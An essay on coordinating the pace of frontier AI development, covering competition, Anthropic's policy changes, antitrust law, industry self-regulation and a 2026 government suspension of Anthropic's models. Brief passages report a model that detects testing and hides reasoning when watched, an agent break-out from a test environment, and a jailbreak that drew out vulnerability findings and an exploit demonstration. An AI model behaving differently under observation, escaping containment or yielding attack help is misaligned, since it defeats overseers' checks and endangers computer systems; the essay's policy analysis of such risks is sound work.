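Bank regulation offers a separate argument for looking at the whole industry, which would hold even if companies didn't compete. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound by itself. Many banks that seemed sound held similar mortgage investments and relied on the same kinds of short-term loans, so when some had to sell, prices fell and the others lost money too. Regulators have since added macroprudential rules, which are meant to protect the financial system as a whole. For example, regulators test large banks against the same hypothetical recession and require extra capital from banks whose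 failure would endanger others.

AI developers share methods and weaknesses. Zou, Wang and colleagues found in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of small open models also worked on several companies' commercial chatbots. Those chatbots are long out of date, but developers still share two main ways of checking their models, which are watching how a model behaves in tests and reading the log of its reasoning. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If other companies' models did the same, all of their safety checks could fail for the same reason.

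*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models what happens when employers all adopt the same hiring algorithm. In the model, they can make worse decisions overall because their mistakes no longer cancel out, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for any one employer.

For safety tests, though, whether variety helps depends on the danger. Suppose five developers each use a test that misses a dangerous flaw one time in ten. If the five tests are unrelated, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is 41 percent. If all five developers use the same test, and it either catches the flaw in every model or misses it in every model, both chances are 10 percent. Variety is worse if a single escaped model could cause a catastrophe, and better if the main danger is every system failing at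 once. It would be best to run all five tests on every model. A law that prescribed one approved test would instead leave every developer likely to miss the same flaws.

So the banking argument supports supervising the industry as a system, and perhaps pooling tests, but not slowing everyone down. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thought that joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, though fear of antitrust law might deter companies from trying.

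### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic used the competition argument to justify dropping a promise from its first Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

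Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the reason for changing the company's commitment to pause dangerous AI development. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do their safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

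The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, the company plans to keep records of all its critical development work and search them for signs of trouble. It recommends that the industry do much more. Every developer should make a strong argument that its models wouldn't make any user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting that standard alone.

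An appendix describes two cases in which the company would still delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety matches theirs.

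In the game's terms, Anthropic promises to be careful when it has no rival and when its rivals are careful. It doesn't promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a delay would hurt it most. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an addition from April 2026 saying that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to Anthropic. Two companies could keep each other careful with matching conditional promises, but each would need to know what the other was doing, and Anthropic expects it often won't have enough information.

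In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed the political climate and the state of testing as well as competition. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. The company also cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

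Anthropic added that it had introduced its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. The claim that competition makes safeguards unaffordable is therefore about more expensive ones that the company had not yet had to adopt.

OpenAI has a clause with a similar effect. Rodriguez reports that the company changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses all three leading developers of walking back or working around their safety commitments over two years. If that is right, company promises are weak protection, whether competition or something else led the developers to do this.

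### The employees' letter

Some of the people leading AI development have asked for a way to slow it. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary but didn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and they didn't all agree on the details. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company and expected that the world might one day need to pace AI, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

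John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In game theory, common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This could help if companies privately favoured a slowdown but each believed that its rivals didn't. In the two-company game, however, both players know all the payoffs and race anyway, so they would also need a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating. The letter calls for developing such tools but doesn't describe them.

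In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist and Khan identify three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with the risk. They consider the first two claims uncertain but credible enough to justify preparations that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. Asking for the option is easier to defend than asking for a slowdown, because governments can build the option before they know whether they will need it.

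### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went beyond asking for the option to slow down and gave two reasons to do so that September. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-out from OpenAI's test environment. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, though he pointed out that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

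He argued that a pause would not have been useful in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, called for one lasting six months. In his view, the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous AI might behave. Felstead instead argues that the appeal failed because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow if it paused. Both explanations may be true. But if a pause would have been of little use anyway, the failed appeal is weaker evidence that competition prevents a useful one.

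Amodei proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes agreement difficult.
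3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, despite the difficulty of verifying that they comply.

Penalties and conditional promises work only if someone can detect violations, which is the evaluators' role. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic could commit to this step immediately because a company can let evaluators in without losing much to a rival. The other two steps would bind its rivals. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei didn't propose to halt training, and he wanted companies to work on voluntary standards while legislatures were still debating.

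The legislators behind the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois expressed a similar view that month in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), calling coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. Their laws set duties for each company separately and do not limit the industry's pace.

Anthropic then slowed down somewhat on its own. In November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. It had also begun to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable successors, with an exemption for safety work. He wanted Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's steps show that a company under competitive pressure can still show some restraint, but outsiders can't easily verify how much, so rivals have little reason to match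 it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

### Can competition make AI safer?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September 2026 that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. A company's willingness to delay one release is some evidence that it can be careful without a joint rule, but a company gives up less by delaying when it expects to catch up soon.

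Competition might make companies safer. Amodei holds a version of this view, which he calls the "race to the top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar scaling policies within months of its first one, which is some evidence for the wider claim.

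In the two-company game, such pressure would have to change the payoffs. For a company to do better by being careful when its rival is careful, customers and recruits who prefer careful companies would have to cut a lone racer's earnings from 8 to below 7. For it to do better by being careful when its rival races, they would have to raise the careful company's earnings from 2 to above 3. A reputation for safety might achieve this for a cheap precaution, but that is harder to imagine for a pause of several months. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic pulls its rivals into a race for better safety and a race for more powerful AI at the same time. Amodei concedes part of this, saying that his method works best for the leading company and that a company in the lead also speeds up the field.

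Other critics distrust the companies' motives. The Las Vegas Review-Journal, in an editorial reprinted by the Times Leader, saw the call for regulation as an attempt by the top companies to secure their position. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, feared that rules for laboratories with "armies of lawyers" would let them shut everyone else out. A joint limit could well have that effect, since an agreement to slow down also protects whoever is ahead. The danger may be real whatever the companies' motives, but those motives are a reason not to let the leading companies write the terms alone.

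Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research itself would slow. He thought companies could still withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A joint limit on releases alone would leave companies free to use their newest models internally to build better ones, which is the process Amodei most wants to slow.

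### How much time does a lead buy?

The Review-Journal also objected that stopping American innovation wouldn't hinder China. The two-company game supports this objection, because if the players are American and Chinese developers, a penalty on every American developer binds only one side. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump gave a similar reason for refusing a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But Alberto thought China was too far behind for Amodei's plan to endanger the Western lead.

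Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In November, Amodei said the American lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. He has an interest in the matter, but his figure is close to Epoch's and more recent.

If the American lead is seven months and Chinese companies keep their present speed whatever the Americans do, American companies could fall seven months behind their original schedule before losing the lead. Chinese companies would catch up in seven months if the Americans stopped completely, or in fourteen if the Americans went at half speed and made seven months' progress in that time. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a fifth of the seven-month lead if its American rivals waited too.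 Amodei, however, hopes to gain "even an extra year or two", which is longer than the usual lead.

A slowdown that long would need China's cooperation, unless Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. It may, since developers can train on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and China needs advanced chips that the United States can withhold. Amodei supports chip controls, better protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. We can't tell from the size of the gap whether Chinese companies are mainly following American ones or advancing on their own. The lead would last longer than seven months only if they are mainly following, because they would then slow when the leaders slowed.

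Open-weight models raise a similar problem, and Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that open models trailed closed ones by about four to eight months. Amodei's company says it has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. A joint limit on the leading companies would therefore leave other developers free to keep publishing. But open-weight developers couldn't copy a dangerous ability from the leaders unless the leaders had built it. If they did, and the lag stayed the same, defenders would have about four to eight months to prepare before anyone could download a model with that ability.

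## Can the industry regulate itself?

Developers could in principle agree on a joint limit without waiting for legislators, but antitrust law makes that risky in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", and a deal among rivals to produce less is a standard example. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. Felstead concluded in June 2026 that the company's lawyers may have good reason to advise against such an agreement.

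### What rivals may agree on

American courts judge agreements between competitors in one of two ways. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this group. If two laboratories agreed to hold back their next models for six months because they feared the models could escape, a court applying the per se rule would not accept that danger as a defense.

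They might lose under the rule of reason too. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, because Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more confident. He argues, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the law already protects them.

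The legal risk of a pause depends largely on how the companies design it. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they sign a contract to stop, a court might apply the per se rule. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt work at the others.

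Written commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause credible, but they also make it legally dangerous, because a plaintiff would use them to prove that the companies had an agreement.

Other kinds of cooperation are safer. The rough ranking below is based on Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The details of an agreement could move it up or down.

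| Cooperation | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents, attacks and weaknesses to each other | Low | Companies exchange technical facts, not prices or plans |
| Testing each other's models | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones | Unreleased models can reveal a rival's plans |
| Common safety standards | Moderate | A standard can shut out small rivals or discourage companies from doing better |
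| An agreed pause | High | It limits output |

Clubic reports that European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies would take a similar risk if they agreed on a safety standard and promised not to exceed it. The risk would be much smaller if each company remained free to do more.

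OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared that going further would draw regulators' scrutiny. By September 2026, OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver for such talks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. So the law evidently doesn't stop companies from discussing safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

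Companies can reduce the risk further by agreeing to work on safety rather than to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a plan to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories made trouble for themselves by talking about a slowdown. In his view, they could have stressed common safety protocols, with any delay as a side effect.

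*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace. The plaintiffs claimed that the companies had made an illegal agreement and that a slowdown would make subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Their evidence includes the other executives' public support for Amodei's essay and the employees' letter of July. This evidence is thin because American courts generally require more than similar behaviour to infer an agreement. A signed pause would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

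The potential damages are large. If 10 million subscribers each paid $240 a year for a service and a court found that they had received 5 percent less value, their loss would be $120 million. Antitrust law triples damages, so the companies would owe $360 million.

### What an exemption would change

Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk for some joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act directs courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $120 million in the example. But the act doesn't protect agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests extending the act to pauses that are tied to a specific safety trigger, limited in time, and open to review.

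His other model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats. Congress could write a similar exemption for AI risks. It would cover warnings about a dangerous model but not necessarily an agreement to stop building one. The 2015 act is due to lapse on 11 December 2026. The House has passed an extension to 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, which was stuck in the Senate in early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

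Guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, would be quicker. They could explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would judge under the rule of reason, and the Justice Department could review a particular proposal in advance. But guidance controls only what the agencies do. Customers and state attorneys general could still sue, though judges might find the guidance persuasive. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that orders developers to stop when their models reach a specified danger level, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

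Federal officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for one while also lobbying for regulation. Two days later Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the government was considering whether to extend its guidance on sharing cybersecurity information to AI. He offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

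Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the companies had approached both regulators and Congress about a broad exemption by 7 October. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the defence bill.

The agencies were already rewriting their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They had issued the old ones in 2000 and withdrawn them in December 2024. Most of the antitrust experts questioned in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One warned against letting officials trade competition for safety at all, because they have no expertise in safety and exceptions for other social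 goals would soon follow. Neither agency appears to have issued guidance on AI safety cooperation by early December.

### The White House accord

The companies have made one joint commitment with the government. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. It is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

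1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
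4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee all this and receive the auditors' reports.

The companies will also meet to set standards and best practices. The accord has no legal force, and its signatories accept only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. None of the four layers limits the pace of development.

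The third promise is weaker than it sounds, because the audit would check whether a company follows its own rules, but not whether those rules are adequate. A company whose rules require it to look for signs of escape once a month could pass by doing so reliably, even if an agent can escape in an afternoon. The meetings on common standards might solve this, but the same companies would set the standards.

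The accord is fairly safe under antitrust law because each company is responsible for its own controls. The meetings still carry the usual risks of setting standards with competitors, and the president's signature doesn't exempt them from the Sherman Act.

More than two months later, the companies had mostly set deadlines for hiring the auditors and forming the board committees. Trump also created an interagency Super Intelligence Force in October, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due at the beginning of February 2027.

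New Justice Department guidance might indirectly give the accord some force. Announced on 3 December, it is for prosecutors who assess compliance programmes at companies that build or use AI. The guidance emphasises continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what automated systems may do, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). Prosecutors already consider such programmes when they decide how to treat corporate misconduct, so they could treat a company more harshly if it had skipped its promised audit. But this would matter only once they suspected a crime.

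### How nuclear plants police each other

American nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that regulated itself well. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

INPO sends a team to inspect each plant about every two years. The team includes people who work at other companies' plants and know how a good one runs. The inspectors watch the operators at work, interview managers and rate the plant. INPO keeps the rating from the public, which makes it easier for employees to talk about mistakes.

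Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO made companies care about these ratings. It presented them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant was embarrassed in front of his peers. Good ratings also helped lower insurance premiums. And every executive had reason to worry about the worst plant in the country, since another meltdown could have turned the public against the whole industry.

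Embarrassment wasn't always enough to make a plant improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked partly because a public regulator could close a plant when that pressure failed.

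Most nuclear utilities also had a local monopoly, so a utility lost no customers by explaining to another how it had prevented an accident. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute like INPO for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies compete with each other and guard their technology more closely than nuclear utilities do.

### Brokers under a public regulator

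The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is also a private organisation, but it has more power than INPO. The law generally requires American brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Members fund FINRA through fees, so the government does not have to pay for its inspectors.

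An industry body can miss serious wrongdoing even with public backing. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor while he ran his fraud, which the SEC also missed. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't constitutionally expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power by itself. A law that let a private organisation shut down an AI developer would face the same objection.

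Amodei's embedded evaluators would have lasting access, so they would see more than either body's inspectors. They would come from independent organisations such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do, so a company wouldn't have to show its secrets to a rival. Holland & Knight notes that this step doesn't require competitors to coordinate. But under a voluntary arrangement the evaluators would have no power to stop anything. If they reported that a company had broken its promises, its customers, its employees or the government would have to act on the report.

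Anthropic's draft federal bill would require developers above a certain size to let evaluators registered with the Commerce Department assess them regularly. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it, and the department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

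| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who checks | What can happen to a company that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | All operators of US nuclear plants | INPO staff and people from other plants | A bad rating and higher insurance costs; the public regulator can close the plant |
| FINRA | Brokers that deal with the public, by law | FINRA's inspectors | A fine, suspension or expulsion, subject to SEC review |
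| White House accord | Six companies, by choice | An outside auditor | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies that volunteer | Independent organisations | An unfavourable report |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers, by law | Evaluators registered with the government | A court can halt the model if the danger is imminent and severe |

Frontier AI shares some of the conditions that made INPO work. There are few companies, their staff know the most about the technology, and one company's accident can hurt the others. For example, the four nonprofit groups that sued in November asked the court to restrain five developers, although the worst known break-out had happened at OpenAI.

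The differences are larger. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they have more to lose by being open than nuclear operators did. Nuclear engineers in 1979 knew a lot about how a reactor should run, while AI researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous. INPO included every American nuclear operator, but a similar group of frontier AI developers would leave out most of the companies that publish open-weight models, including the Chinese ones.

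The United States has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. Officials got Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, but they did so through a single order, not through a permanent regulator with its own inspectors and published standards. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could still spread good practices among companies that wanted them, but it would be much less useful against a company that resisted.

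### Who would benefit from the rules?

Creating a public regulator also has dangers. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly benefits them. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or help to fix prices. Stigler noted, for example, that the federal board regulating American airlines hadn't allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

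His explanation was that a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than a large public. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $2 a year each and brings five companies $40 million each. Every company has good reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly any customer will spend time fighting over $2, so politicians hear mostly from the companies.

Ferguson, a market-minded critic, worries about combining AI regulation with an antitrust exemption, which he compared to digging a moat. His point is a good one, because if the leading companies had only the exemption, newcomers could take their customers while they slowed down. Rules that kept out newcomers would still leave the leading companies competing with each other. With both, they could hold back their products without losing customers.

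David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, saw the request as the latest attempt by Silicon Valley's established companies to shape the rules. Gomez competes with those companies, so he has an interest too. The suspicion extends beyond the right and the companies' rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

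One reply is that the proposed rules would spare small companies. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover a developer only if it trained very large models and also either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Suppose the yearly audits and paperwork cost $5 million. Without a threshold, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.025 percent. The threshold would exempt the start-up, and a company that had just reached $500 million in AI revenue would spend 1 percent of that revenue.

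The threshold addresses most of the complaint about start-ups, provided that later legislators don't lower it. It doesn't stop a large company from capturing regulation by keeping its own duties too light. Under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and it would need a judge's approval. There are decent arguments for requiring a judge, but Anthropic had to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks that summer, so it has an obvious interest in making suspensions harder.

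Stigler's theory that companies can gradually take over a public agency does not support self-regulation, because companies already largely control a private body that they founded and pay for.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argues that existing law is sufficient to deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and contains no exception for AI, Mondaq reports. If she is right, officials can act against a dangerous product now, and a voluntary code may do harm by giving them an excuse to wait while companies get credit for regulating themselves.

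The White House accord gives this objection some support. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring thought the accord seemed to go in the other direction, towards what the president called "self-policing". But Trump opposed stricter regulation anyway, so he might have done just as little without the accord. The Justice Department's guidance in December also suggests that federal prosecutors are still interested in AI companies.

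Self-regulation and public enforcement can work together, as they do in finance. An agency could register private evaluators, check some of their work and keep its own power to punish developers. Legislators would have to make sure passing a private audit didn't protect a developer from public enforcement.

Public supervision could also reduce the antitrust risk, but the supervisor may let firms restrict competition for years. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that members of the New York Stock Exchange hadn't broken antitrust law by fixing the commissions they charged, because Congress had given the SEC authority over those commissions. By then the SEC had abolished fixed commissions, but only after allowing them for about forty years.

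## What happens when a government acts against one company?

In June 2026 the US government made one developer, Anthropic, withdraw its best products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them on 9 June and had to shut them off three days later. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

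### The order of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to send either model abroad or provide it to a foreigner anywhere, according to the text quoted by News Times (2026). This included foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, Gizmodo reports. It couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

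The government published neither the order nor the reasons for it, as Just Security pointed out at the time, but reporters obtained the letter within days. In it, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He didn't mention cybersecurity. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

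Anthropic learned from officials that they believed someone had found a jailbreak for Fable, a way around its safeguards. The finding came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had got Fable to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. In the government's version, as told by David Sacks and summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the jailbreak was grave, and the government acted only after Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other public models could find them too. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, some of them much weaker, could reproduce the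 one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but the government knew of Amazon's report and could have run the same comparison.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That depends on the standard. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak. If so, a rule that one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model would take every frontier model off the market. But the government might have had a narrower rule in mind that would have spared most models, such as one that treats even a small gap as unacceptable in a model with Mythos's exceptional hacking ability. Since the government never stated its standard, neither Anthropic nor its rivals could tell which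 rule applied.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure by Anthropic's account, while Sacks's account implies a high score. A scale wouldn't have settled the argument, but both sides would have seen that they disagreed about something they could test.

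Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

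Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It had also promised the government expanded early access to important future models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. The order got quick results. But some of these promises go well beyond fixing one weakness, and a company whose best products are off the market can't easily refuse.

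### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs an export licence. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds as a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

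Neither ground fits well. When someone abroad asks Fable a question, the answer crosses the border but the model stays on the provider's computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members didn't think the law already covered it. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered Canadians as well as Russians.

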